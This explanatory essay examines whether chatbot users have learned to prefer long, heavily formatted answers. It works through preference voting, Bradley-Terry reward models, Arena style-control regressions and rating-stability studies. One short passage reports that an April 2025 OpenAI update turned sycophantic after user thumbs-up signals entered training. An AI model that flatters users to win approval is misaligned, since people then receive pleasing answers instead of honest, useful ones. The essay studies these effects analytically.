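# Whether chatbot users acquire a taste for long, heavily formatted answers

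## The question and the terms it needs

When people compare two chatbot answers and vote for the better one, they tend to choose the longer one, and the one with more headers, bold text, lists and emoji. Companies that build chatbots use votes like these to train later versions, so a chatbot's style depends partly on what users like. It is an open question whether users have also acquired a taste for long, heavily formatted answers by reading a great many of them.

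Suppose a user asks two chatbots how to sleep better. The first replies in two sentences, "Go to bed at the same hour every night and skip coffee after lunch. A dark, quiet room helps too." The second replies in 300 words, with headers for tonight and the long run, a bulleted list under each, a moon emoji, the one rule to remember in bold near the bottom, and a suggestion to see a doctor if nothing works. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the training method of that name, prints a pair much like this one and attributes the short answer to an early language model.

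A person might vote for the long answer for any of several reasons, and the vote doesn't show which one applied. The long answer may contain a tip that the person needed and the short one lacks. The person may be unable to judge sleep advice and take the length and tidy layout as signs of a thorough answer. Headers may make information quicker to find. Or the person may just like answers that look like that, a taste that could come from school handouts and health websites, or from two or three years of chatbot answers.

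### From a vote to a trained model

The best-known public site where people vote on chatbot answers is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the site, describes the procedure. A visitor types any question, two anonymous models answer, and the site reveals which models they were only after the visitor picks the answer he or she prefers. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes that people cast after seeing the names do not count towards the public ranking, and the company shares de-identified conversations with model developers.

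Chatbot companies also ask users which answers they prefer inside their own products. ChatGPT has shown users two answers under the line "Which response do you prefer?" One user, in a forum post titled *Stupid Feature*, complained that the two answers sometimes differed in little more than a capital letter and sometimes were both wrong. Google runs similar comparisons in AI Studio, its tool for developers. Companies also pay people to compare answers. *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, a sample set by Lambert (2023), uses a scale from 1 to 8 and defines the more helpful answer as the one the reader personally finds more useful, so ratings can depend heavily on personal taste.

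A rater is anyone whose judgement is recorded in one of these ways, whether a paid worker, a volunteer or an ordinary user. Preference data are the records of those judgements. A chosen answer may be incorrect because, as Lambert points out, it only has to be preferred to the alternative on the screen.

Training can involve far more answers than people could ever vote on, so developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict the votes. It takes in a question and an answer and puts out a single number, a score *r*. The usual recipe borrows a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

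$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of winning the vote, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. During training the reward model goes through the recorded pairs, and for each pair an algorithm adjusts it so as to shrink the quantity −log *P*, where *P* is the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice. In effect the chosen answer's score goes up and the rejected answer's score goes down. (Arena ranks whole models with the same formula.)

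Suppose, for example, that raters saw 1,000 pairs of a long and a short answer and chose the long one 600 times. A reward model that could detect only which answer was longer would score the long one ln(600/400), or about 0.41 points, higher. The gap would be the same whether the raters who chose the long answer enjoyed its length, took it for a sign of care, or found a useful extra fact in it. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, from a course that accompanies the book, makes the general point that the single score combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with whatever the voting interface nudged the rater towards.

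Developers then use the reward model in post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Without post-training, a language model just continues text. When Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model, was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush and then went on to Jeb Bush, an online gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Lambert divides post-training into three kinds. In one, the model imitates example answers. In another, it writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely in future; some methods skip the separate reward model and learn from the pairs directly. The newest kind rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem.

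The preference stage can visibly change a model's style. Lambert prints two answers from the open model Tülu 3 70B to a question about what reinforcement learning from human feedback is. Before the preference stage, the model wrote four paragraphs of ordinary prose. After it, the model gave similar information at greater length, in a numbered list with bold labels, followed by further lists of applications and challenges. This happened even though the developers had used a training method with a built-in control for length. This is one hand-picked pair, so it illustrates the direction of the change but not its usual size.

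Votes are only one of the signals used to train chatbots. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a weighted mix of reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. In an April 2025 update, the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the mix. It began to withdraw the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, and it thought the clicks had probably amplified the shift. Many developers also use other AI models to judge answers, and according to Lambert nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI judgements behind the latest models.

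The formatting comes from markdown, a way of marking up plain text with ordinary punctuation. Gruber (2004) released it for people who write for the web. A number sign at the start of a line makes a header, a hyphen makes a bullet, and two asterisks on each side of a word make it bold. This suits a language model because its output is text. The model produces the punctuation, and the chat window displays the formatting. Emoji are ordinary characters and need no markup. A short program can count all of these, so researchers work with style features, which are countable properties of an answer's presentation: its length, headers, bold text, lists and emoji.

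### Four separate claims

The suspicion that chatbots have taught people to like chatbot style combines four claims, each of which can be true even if the next is false: that people vote for the style, that they do so because they have a taste for it, that they learned the taste from chatbots, and that retraining strengthens the taste.

There is good evidence that answers in this style win more votes. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, found the pattern in about 137,000 French votes, and *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that votes on Chatbot Arena encouraged structured formatting and verbosity more than the other traits it measured. But the counts would look the same if no rater cared about style. If longer answers are more often complete, someone who wants only completeness will usually vote for the longer answer.

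A taste, more narrowly, means liking a style for itself, even when the rater knows that the content is the same. The main rival explanation is that raters use style as a quality cue, a visible feature from which they guess at something harder to check. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, take this idea from the "lens model" in the psychology of judgement, in which a reader cannot observe a quality such as informativeness directly and has to infer it from what is on the page. Someone buying a used car may similarly pick the cleaner of two because it seems likely to have the better engine, without caring about cleanliness itself. If the buyer learns that the engines are identical, the preference may vanish. Telling raters that two answers have the same content would likewise show whether they were using style as a cue or had a taste for it.

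Chen and colleagues also draw on research which found that people often construct a preference when they are asked for it. The person with the sleep question might have been content with a two-sentence answer if it had not looked thin next to a 300-word one. A vote between the two could record a judgement that formed during the comparison and will be gone a minute later, which does not fit the word "taste" well.

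Studies can measure a rater's length weight, which is how much the rater's judgement of an answer rises with its length, other measured things being equal. The term is neutral about the cause, since a positive length weight could come from a taste, a cue, or useful content that the researchers did not measure.

Even if users do prefer long, heavily formatted answers, they may have had that taste long before chatbots existed. In that case, the votes that shaped the first chatbots already reflected it. Vote counts from a single year cannot show whether people learned the taste from chatbots. Testing that requires comparing people with different histories of chatbot use, or the same people at different times.

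For the taste to grow through retraining, users' preferences must also shape new models, and those models must strengthen the taste of the people who vote next. The first step is hardly disputed. Arena, then called LMArena, told its users that their preferences had already changed how models are trained and which ones get released. On the second, Lambert says flatly that human preferences "constantly drift", but lists as an open question how the repetitive labelling of answers shifts a rater's own preferences. A learned taste might also stop growing. A person could have picked up a liking for bullet points from ChatGPT in 2023 and have liked them exactly as much ever since. Developers can also correct for length during training, which would weaken the cycle even if users still had the taste.

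### Innate, prior and learned tastes

An innate taste is one people would have whatever they had read. A prior taste is one they learned before chatbots, from school, books, the web or work. Prior tastes are also learned in the everyday sense, but here "learned taste" means only one acquired by using chatbots. The same person can have tastes of all three kinds.

"Innate" is hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) reviews proposals to define it by what the genes specify, by what develops the same way across environments, by how strongly development resists disturbance, and by what the environment triggers. It finds shortcomings in all of them, and some philosophers and scientists would rather drop the distinction. "Whatever they had read" is close to the second proposal but much narrower, since it varies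 only one part of the environment, reading.

By that definition, nobody has an innate taste for markdown headers, because a header has no appeal as a header to someone who cannot read. The realistic question is therefore whether people acquired the taste from chatbots or from earlier reading, which exposed them to similar formatting long before. Textbooks have headings, office slides have bullets, and programmers who used question-and-answer sites in the 2010s were reading markdown-formatted answers years before ChatGPT existed.

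Something more general that happens to favour the style could be innate, such as a liking for whatever is easy to process. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) argue in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* that the more easily people take something in, the more they like it. In one experiment they review, people saw slightly degraded pictures of everyday objects, each just after an outline that flashed by too quickly to notice. When the outline matched the picture, people recognised the picture faster, and participants whose task was to rate the pictures liked it more. In another experiment, sensors on the face picked up activity in the smiling muscle within three seconds of an easily processed image, before the participants had given any opinion of it.

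Pictures of desks are quite different from sleep advice, but the idea extends to text naturally enough. Headers and bullets plausibly make a text easier to scan, so a general liking for ease could show up as a liking for headers. It explains a liking for length much less well, because 300 words take more work to read than two sentences. It also doesn't rule out a role for experience. Reber and colleagues count repetition among the things that make processing easier, so someone who has read a thousand bulleted answers should find the next one easier than a newcomer would. The liking for ease may be inborn, while what a reader finds easy depends on what they have read before.

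The other general candidate is a tendency to treat quantity as a sign of effort, which would at least explain a preference for length. This is a conjecture. Even if the tendency is inborn, it would be a quality cue by the definition above, because a rater who reasons this way wants effort and would accept a shorter answer if sure of the effort behind it.

A thought experiment shows what "learned" means here. Suppose two people of the same age, schooling, job and reading habits rate 100 pairs of answers. Each pair holds a short plain version and a long formatted version of the same content, and both people know that the content is the same. Both choose the long version in the same 55 pairs. A coin toss then decides which of them spends a year using a terse chatbot that answers in a couple of plain sentences, and which uses an effusive one that answers in 300 words with headers and emoji. The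 two chatbots are right equally often. At the end of the year both people rate the same pairs again, and the user of the terse chatbot chooses the long version in 52 pairs and the user of the effusive one in 65. The difference of 13 pairs is learned taste, because any preference the two had from birth or school affects both numbers equally and cancels out.

The two chatbots need to be equally accurate because if the effusive one were right more often than the terse one, its user would have good grounds for treating length as a sign of accuracy, and might have learned a cue rather than a taste. Knowing that the content matches is meant to keep the user from relying on that cue. The starting scores are needed because the final gap alone cannot show whose preferences changed. Even with those scores, it would help to include a third person who used no chatbot all year, in case everyone's preferences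 had shifted for some unrelated reason. A real version would need many people in each group, since with only one the gap might be luck.

The user of the effusive chatbot could instead acquire a taste for short answers. After a year of scrolling past headers and emoji to find the one line that mattered, they might choose the long version in only 40 pairs out of 100.

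## How strongly votes favour length and formatting

The crudest measure is how often the longer answer wins. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people at a conference and online compared answers from a group of chatbots, most of them trained by AI agents from the same base model. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner.

That may overstate how much voters like length, because some of those chatbots were better than others. If the better ones also wrote more, long answers would win often even among voters who paid no attention to length. The usual way to separate the two effects is style control, a regression that estimates each model's strength and the effect of style on votes at the same time.

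### How style control works

Arena estimates the scores in its Bradley-Terry formula by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting outcomes that can go one of two ways. Each vote becomes a row in a table with one column per model. If model A was on the left and model B on the right, the row has +1 in A's column, −1 in B's column, and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying each entry by that model's strength, β, and adding up the row gives β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub>, which the formula converts into the probability that A wins. The regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes as likely as possible. To get leaderboard points, the site multiplies the strengths by about 174 and adds a constant, so that a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning.

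The version with style comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, an August 2024 post by the research group that then ran the site. It adds four columns to the table, one each for length, headers, lists and bold text:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

Each *z* measures how far the two answers differ in one style feature, and each γ is a style coefficient. The computer fits the γs and the strengths together from the votes. If all the γs were zero, this would be the plain formula again.

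A small example shows how votes can separate strength from style. Suppose a model called Wordy beats a model called Terse in 600 votes out of 1,000. Plain Bradley-Terry puts Wordy ahead by ln(600/400), which is 0.41, or about 70 points. In 800 of those votes, though, Wordy's answer was twice as long as Terse's, and Wordy won 500 of them. In the other 200 the answers happened to be equally long, and Wordy won 100. Since the two models are level when their answers are the same length, the regression sets the gap in strength to zero and puts Wordy's whole advantage down to length. If Wordy had *always* written twice as much, there would be no votes at equal length to learn from, and these data could not separate the two explanations. (With dozens of models, comparisons against other opponents help to fill such gaps.)

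The length difference needs some care, because 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. LMSYS measures length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and divides the difference by the total:

$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

This measure divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. A 20-token gap therefore gives 0.02 (20/1020) for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 (20/60) for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The result always lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the ratio of the two lengths, so an answer twice as long as the other scores 0.33 however long they are.

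LMSYS gives the same formula for markdown. An answer with one header scores 1 against an answer with none, and so does an answer with twelve. The measure therefore captures whether an answer has headers better than how many it has.

The last step is to divide each difference by its standard deviation, which measures how much it typically varies from one vote to the next. Each coefficient then describes the effect of a fairly ordinary difference in that feature, so the coefficients for length and bold text can be compared.

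### What the Chatbot Arena votes showed

LMSYS fitted the regression three times, once with all four features, once with markdown alone and once with length alone. The last column below converts the four-feature coefficients into a chance of winning.

| Style feature | All four features | Markdown only | Length only | Chance of winning with one standard deviation more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 | 56.2% |
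| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – | 50.8% |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – | 50.6% |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | – | 50.5% |

To do the conversion for length, take two equally strong models whose answers have the same markdown. The strengths cancel, the three markdown terms are zero, and only the length term remains:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.249}} \approx 0.562$$

An answer that is one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 56 votes in 100 instead of 50, which is equivalent to about 43 leaderboard points. An answer two standard deviations longer wins 62 votes in 100. The number of extra words in a standard deviation depends on how much answer lengths varied on the site. If we assume, purely for illustration, that one standard deviation was 0.33 on the ratio scale, then an answer twice as long as its rival would win 56% of votes.

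This advantage is real but moderate. It is far below the 72% in Huang and colleagues' raw count, but the two figures come from different voters and models, and the raw count does not control for model strength.

Length clearly affected votes more than markdown did. If two answers were equally long and one had more lists, headers and bold text, by one standard deviation on all three, it would win only about 52% of the time. Markdown looks more important when the regression leaves length out, with the coefficient for lists rising from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient for lists then includes some of the effect of length, or at least an effect that the two share. Leaving out markdown instead raises the length coefficient only from 0.249 to 0.267.

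Even moderate coefficients can reorder a leaderboard when many models have similar scores. When the regression included all four features, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th, while the latest ChatGPT model stayed first. In a separate ranking for hard questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for first and Claude 3 Opus from 14th to 7th, while GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th.

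Length did not explain every change in rank, however. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus only from 16th to 14th, but controlling for markdown alone moved it to 8th, presumably because it used little markdown compared with its rivals. A coefficient describes the average vote, so a model with an unusual style can gain or lose a good deal from a feature that hardly matters on average.

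### Emoji, tone and the default ranking

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) extended the regression to emoji and tone. An AI model sorted each chatbot's side of a conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive, and was told to ignore how cheerful or gloomy the subject was. The length coefficient was 0.238, close to the earlier value. The coefficient for the number of emoji was −0.004, so extra emoji had practically no effect once the regression accounted for tone and the other features.

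Tone itself had a small effect. The coefficients ranged from −0.043 for negative answers to 0.029 for very positive ones, with neutral answers at −0.026. When Chen and colleagues removed length and markdown from the regression, the very positive coefficient rose to 0.042 and the neutral one fell to −0.046. This suggests that cheerful answers also tended to be long or heavily formatted. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the adjusted ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

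The effect looks much larger in the raw win rates, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But these rates, like the raw count for length, do not control for model or length. Very negative answers are an exception to the pattern, beating neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this is because users ask for negative answers, with requests such as "Roast me".

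Style control began as an option on the leaderboard and has been the default view since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. The change affects the published ranking but not the votes, so training a reward model on the raw votes still exposes it to any preference for length in them.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the company set its ranking of web-search answers to plain Bradley-Terry, without the default style adjustment, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. Search answers come with sources and citations, so extra length may mean something different to readers.

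Arena has since used the same technique for biases unrelated to markdown. In 2026 it began to turn some ordinary conversations on its site into comparisons partway through. It found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a column for each bias, which adjusts for the advantage but doesn't explain it. Users might have liked an answer that matched what they had just been reading, or a model might be better at continuing a conversation started by another model from the same company.

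### Votes in the middle of a conversation

People who visit a site to vote on chatbot answers may judge them differently from people who want help with a task, such as writing a letter. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on votes from people who are already using a chatbot. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, runs a chat application that offers many models. The application occasionally invites users to compare two answers, and they can decline before seeing either. If they accept, the answers appear side by side without the models' names. One comes from the model they were already using and the other from a challenger. Users can choose the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad", and the conversation continues from the winner.

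The users' median age was 31, and 89% had been to college. About a third lived in Asia, a quarter in North America and a fifth in Europe. They mostly asked everyday questions, and only 12% of the requests were for code. About 60% of participants voted three times or fewer, and people with fewer than 20 votes accounted for 95% of the total, so a few frequent voters cannot have produced the results.

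The left answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the right one, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Some votes were ties. If the side of the screen made no difference, about 13% were ties, and the longer answer won about 77% of the votes that picked a winner.

This effect is much bigger than the 56% from Chatbot Arena, but so is the difference in length. Two thousand tokens is roughly 1,500 words. The win rates are also raw, so they include any advantage that long-winded models had from being better overall.

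Scale AI then fitted its own version of style control, using differences in token count, number of markdown elements and loading time. All three had positive effects. The table gives some of the ranks under each control. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that clearly beat it, so several models can share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length | Markdown | Loading time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
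| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and fell the most when Scale AI controlled for length. OpenAI's o3 rose four places under the markdown control because it often returned text without markdown. Scale AI displayed answers as they came, so o3's looked plain beside the others.

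Slower answers also won more often, even though people dislike waiting. Scale AI suggests that users subconsciously took a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought, but allows that some unmeasured difference between the answers might explain the result. A model may, for instance, take longer because it is doing more work on the answer. Adjusting for loading time moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons at length before it answers, from 2nd to 7th.

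### Why datasets disagree about the size of the effect

A feature can matter in a set of votes because raters care about it a lot or because it comes up often. Diners, for example, might almost always avoid restaurants that once gave them food poisoning and only mildly prefer those with good lighting. Lighting could still affect more of their choices, because restaurants often differ in lighting and food poisoning is rare.

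*Feedback Forensics* combines the two quantities in one number. An AI model reads each pair of answers and marks which one shows more of some trait, such as verbosity. The researchers compare these marks with the raters' votes and compute

$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer clearly shows more of the trait. Kappa (κ) measures how far raters' choices agree with the trait beyond chance in those pairs. The researchers compute it as twice the rate of agreement minus 1, so 50% agreement gives 0 and 100% gives 1. If one answer is clearly more verbose in 80% of pairs, and raters choose it in 60% of those, kappa is 0.2 and the strength is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A trait that clearly differs in only 20% of pairs also has a strength of 0.16 if raters choose the answer with more of it in 90% of those pairs.

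On 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena in mid-2024, verbosity had a strength of 0.16 and structured formatting 0.17. Since relevance cannot exceed 1, a strength of 0.16 means that raters chose the more verbose answer at least 58% of the time when the two answers differed in verbosity. Factual correctness scored lower, at 0.11. That score falls when both answers are correct or when the AI model cannot tell which is more correct, so it doesn't show that voters cared less about facts than about layout.

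By the same method, verbosity had about twice the strength on MultiPref that it had on Chatbot Arena. In MultiPref, two experts, two non-experts and an AI model judged each of 10,000 pairs of answers. The strength was 0.30 and 0.32 for the two sets of expert judgements, 0.37 for both sets of non-expert judgements, and 0.38 for the AI model's. The gap between the two datasets could have many causes, because the questions, answers and people all differed. But the experts and non-experts judged the same pairs, so the gap between them must come from something about the raters. The researchers suggest that non-experts relied on simpler rules of thumb.

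*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the preferences that a dataset can measure from the preferences that raters express. A dataset can measure a preference only if its answers differ in the relevant way. If the two answers in every pair had the same layout, the votes could not show which layout raters preferred, however strongly they felt.

A program finds the traits, rather than starting from a list of them. It converts each answer in a pair into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, then subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe these differences with 32 recurring features, of which only about four apply to a typical pair. A language model then describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how much each one changes an answer's chance of winning,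 holding the difference in word count constant.

In the Chatbot Arena data, the two answers differed in markdown-style formatting (headings, lists and bold text) in 45% of pairs. An answer's predicted win rate was 19 percentage points higher when it had more of this formatting than when its rival did. If the advantage is symmetrical, an answer would win about 59 or 60 times in 100 when it had more formatting and 40 or 41 times when it had less. Refusing the user's request had a larger effect, lowering the predicted win rate by 31 points, but came up in only 16% of pairs.

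This seems to contradict LMSYS, which found that markdown barely mattered at equal length, but part of the difference comes from what the two regressions compare. LMSYS measured the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in each markdown feature separately, whereas Movva and colleagues looked at pairs of answers whose overall layouts differed noticeably. They also excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding. Most importantly, LMSYS estimated the strength of each model, and Movva and colleagues did not. If the better models of 2024 also used more markdown, some of the 19 points are due to their quality.

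In French votes, Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation more bold text went with 29% higher odds of winning when their regression ignored which model wrote each answer, but only 11% higher odds when it accounted for the model. With 11% higher odds, the answer with more bold text would win about 53% of otherwise even contests.

In that regression, length raised the odds by 8% and bold text raised them slightly more, the reverse of the order on Chatbot Arena. But the coefficients are not directly comparable, because the French regression uses plain differences in length and markdown while LMSYS uses ratios, and the French one also includes measures of vocabulary and readability. A measure of varied vocabulary raised the odds most, by 17%, and may stand in for specific, well-informed content.

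Length also mattered more among shorter answers, where one standard deviation of extra length went with 45% higher odds of winning. Among answers above the median of 691 tokens, it went with only 6% higher odds. A single length weight for all votes hides this difference, which is what one would expect to see if very short answers often leave something out.

Bold text was associated with 16% higher odds of winning when people voted after one question, but only 3% higher odds when they voted after several. Users chose whether to keep talking, so the people and the questions may have differed between the two groups. The association was positive in all 14 subjects the researchers examined. Among tasks, the only negative estimate was for translation, where there is little reason to use bold, and it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

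More recent votes from Huang and colleagues, analysed with LMSYS's own formula, give yet another ordering. Over two rounds of voting in October 2026, the length coefficient was 0.17 and then 0.39, the list coefficient was 0.29 and then 0.22, and the bold text coefficient was 0.22 and then zero. These estimates rest on only 795 and 1,096 votes, and their intervals are wide. The first length estimate is compatible with anything from no effect to 0.37. Still, the results suggest that lists can matter about as much as length among some voters and some models, even though lists hardly mattered on Chatbot Arena in 2024.

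In at least one setting, longer answers have almost no advantage. *SocialArena* (2026) compared chatbots in role-play and found that the winning answer was the longer one just 51% of the time. The raters followed detailed criteria and had to justify every choice. The answers were also short, and role-play rarely calls for headers. Any of these could explain the result, so it would be premature to credit the criteria alone.

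An average can also hide people who want the opposite. In Community Alignment, a dataset that records who cast each vote, Movva and colleagues found that writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's win rate by 48 points. But raters disagreed about this more than about any other feature, and the researchers estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. One model trained on all the votes would give those people bullet points too.

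### Why a coefficient is not a taste

All of these analyses are observational. The regressions compare answers that happened to differ in length, and such answers usually differ in other ways. Nobody lengthened an answer without changing its content and then showed voters both versions.

Suppose that raters care only about whether an answer contains one useful fact. Long answers contain it 70% of the time and short ones 50% of the time. Out of 100 pairs, only the long answer has the fact in 35 and only the short answer has it in 15. In the remaining 50, both have it or neither does, and the raters choose at random. The long answer therefore wins 35 + 25 = 60 times. A regression that included length but not the fact would give a sizable positive coefficient for length, although no rater cares about length. Style control would then deduct points from models that wrote long answers, including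 some points they had fairly earned by supplying the fact.

LMSYS gives a realistic example of the same problem. When an answer to a reasoning question works through the steps, it is longer than one that only states a conclusion, and it is also more likely to be right.

Controlling for each model's strength does not fully separate a preference for length from a preference for quality, because strength only measures how good a model is on average. Two equally strong models can still give answers of different quality to the same prompt, and the longer answer may be longer because it contains more useful information.

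Comparing evenly matched models helps separate the effect of style from that of model strength. Liu (2026) analysed about 98,000 usable comparisons from a later Chatbot Arena release, using 11 features of style and none of content. Given a random winning case and a random losing case, the style features ranked them correctly 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Between models whose overall win rates were within five points of each other, that figure fell to 58.5%, and the coefficient for word count fell by 76%. Much of the apparent preference for length therefore came from strong models that wrote long answers. The remaining predictive power came mostly from layout. Liu's conclusion that formatting decides close contests is too strong, because 58.5% is not far above guessing and better layout may accompany better content.

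Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether style control removes only a bias. If it did, the adjusted ranking should agree better than the raw one with tests of ability that do not depend on votes. Across the 38 models they could match with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks, the correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjustment for formatting, and 0.64 after adjustment for length and language as well. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation slightly on all seven tests they used, though each of these differences was small enough to be chance. Style control can still change the ranking a lot. On the French site's public leaderboard in July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th, which many people would find more believable.

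This counts against the idea that style is only a distraction from quality. Raters may still have a taste for style, though, because the benchmarks leave out much of what people want from an answer, including whether it is pleasant to read.

It is even harder to tell from arena data whether users have *learned* a taste for length and formatting. The French release does not identify voters, so researchers cannot compare a person's early votes with later ones, or heavy users of chatbots with newcomers. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that even finding out whether presentation sways voters independently of content requires an experiment that varies presentation and keeps content fixed.

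## Whether a vote for a longer answer shows a taste for length

Four people might vote for a 300-word answer about sleep over a two-sentence one for different reasons. Ana wants a tip that only the long answer contains, Ben takes its length as a sign of thoroughness, and Chloe just likes long answers. Dev had no view on how long an answer should be until he had to choose, and the longer one caught his eye.

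A vote for length can therefore come from more useful content, a quality cue, a taste, or a preference formed on the spot. A researcher could tell these apart by changing what the raters see or know. Suppose the researcher padded the two-sentence answer to 300 words without adding information. Ana would have no reason to prefer the padded version, and might choose the short one to save time. Chloe would still choose the padded version, and so would Ben unless he noticed the padding. Telling them that the content was the same would then remove Ben's reason for choosing it but not Chloe's. Dev's choice might change if he saw the original pair again a month later, or if the two answers swapped sides on the screen.

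| Reason for choosing the longer answer | Same content, rater not told | Same content, rater told | Original pair, a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| It contains more of use | No preference, or the shorter one | No preference, or the shorter one | Same choice |
| Length is a quality cue | Longer one | No preference, or the shorter one | Same choice |
| Taste for length | Longer one | Longer one | Same choice |
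| Preference formed on the spot | Whichever stands out | Whichever stands out | May change |

Real raters can have several of these reasons at once. Ben's may also be a good one, since longer answers often are more thorough.

Formatting needs an extra test because headers can help a reader find the right line sooner, even if the words are the same. A reader who chose the formatted version for that reason would keep choosing it after learning that the content matched, just as someone with a taste for headers would. To distinguish the two, a researcher could time how long people take to find a fact in each version, and check whether they still prefer headers when the headers save no time.

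### Preferences formed on the spot

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI developers often treat ratings as preferences without checking that the raters had any. They draw on decades of survey research. In a 1964 study by Converse, people asked the same political questions months apart often gave answers that had little relation to their earlier ones. In experiments on choice, people have picked option A over option B and then given B the higher score when asked to rate each. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that some ratings record no preference, and that others record one the rater formed from whatever stood out at that moment.

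They looked for such ratings in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which people talked to chatbots and scored the replies from 1 to 100. In 683 cases the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Another gave an 87 and then a 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

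Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 cases in which the question, reply and model were identical. They judged that 25 showed no real preference and 14 showed a preference formed on the spot. But they had selected these cases because the scores had changed by at least 15 points, so the proportions cannot be applied to ratings in general. Some of the changes may also have a more ordinary explanation, since PRISM participants scored up to four replies to the same opening message, and a bland greeting could reasonably get a higher score when the other three replies were bad than when they were good.

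The analysis does not test length, and a lack of settled preferences cannot by itself explain why long answers win, because people who choose at random pick the longer answer half the time. Something else must lead people to choose it more often, and length itself is a plausible candidate because anyone can see it at a glance. If length is the cause, Dev is using it much as Ben does, but with less of a reason.

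Random votes can also make the other raters' preference look weaker than it is. Suppose that 40 out of 100 raters toss a coin and the other 60 have a real preference. If the longer answer wins 60 votes, about 20 came from the coin-tossers and 40 from the rest. The longer answer therefore won about 67% of the votes from people with a preference, compared with 60% overall.

Ghafouri and colleagues do not think all ratings are like this. They expect people to have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and they accept that someone who chooses the same answer 75% of the time may have a real but weak preference for it.

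### What raters rewarded when answers were short

Chen and colleagues used the same PRISM data to estimate how much length matters when one person rates several answers to the same question. They analyzed 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 people in 35 countries. In each conversation, up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant scored every answer. The regression compares answers only within a conversation, so the result cannot come from some people scoring generously or some questions needing long answers. It also controls for which model wrote each answer and where the answer appeared on the screen.

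A reply that was one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. This was the largest effect among the 12 features that Chen and colleagues measured, but it was moderate, since the highest and lowest scores in a conversation typically differed by 52 points. One standard deviation more lists and headings raised the score by 1.93 points. Being closer in meaning to the question raised it by 3.69 points, and refusals or reminders that the writer was an AI lowered it by 2.14 points.

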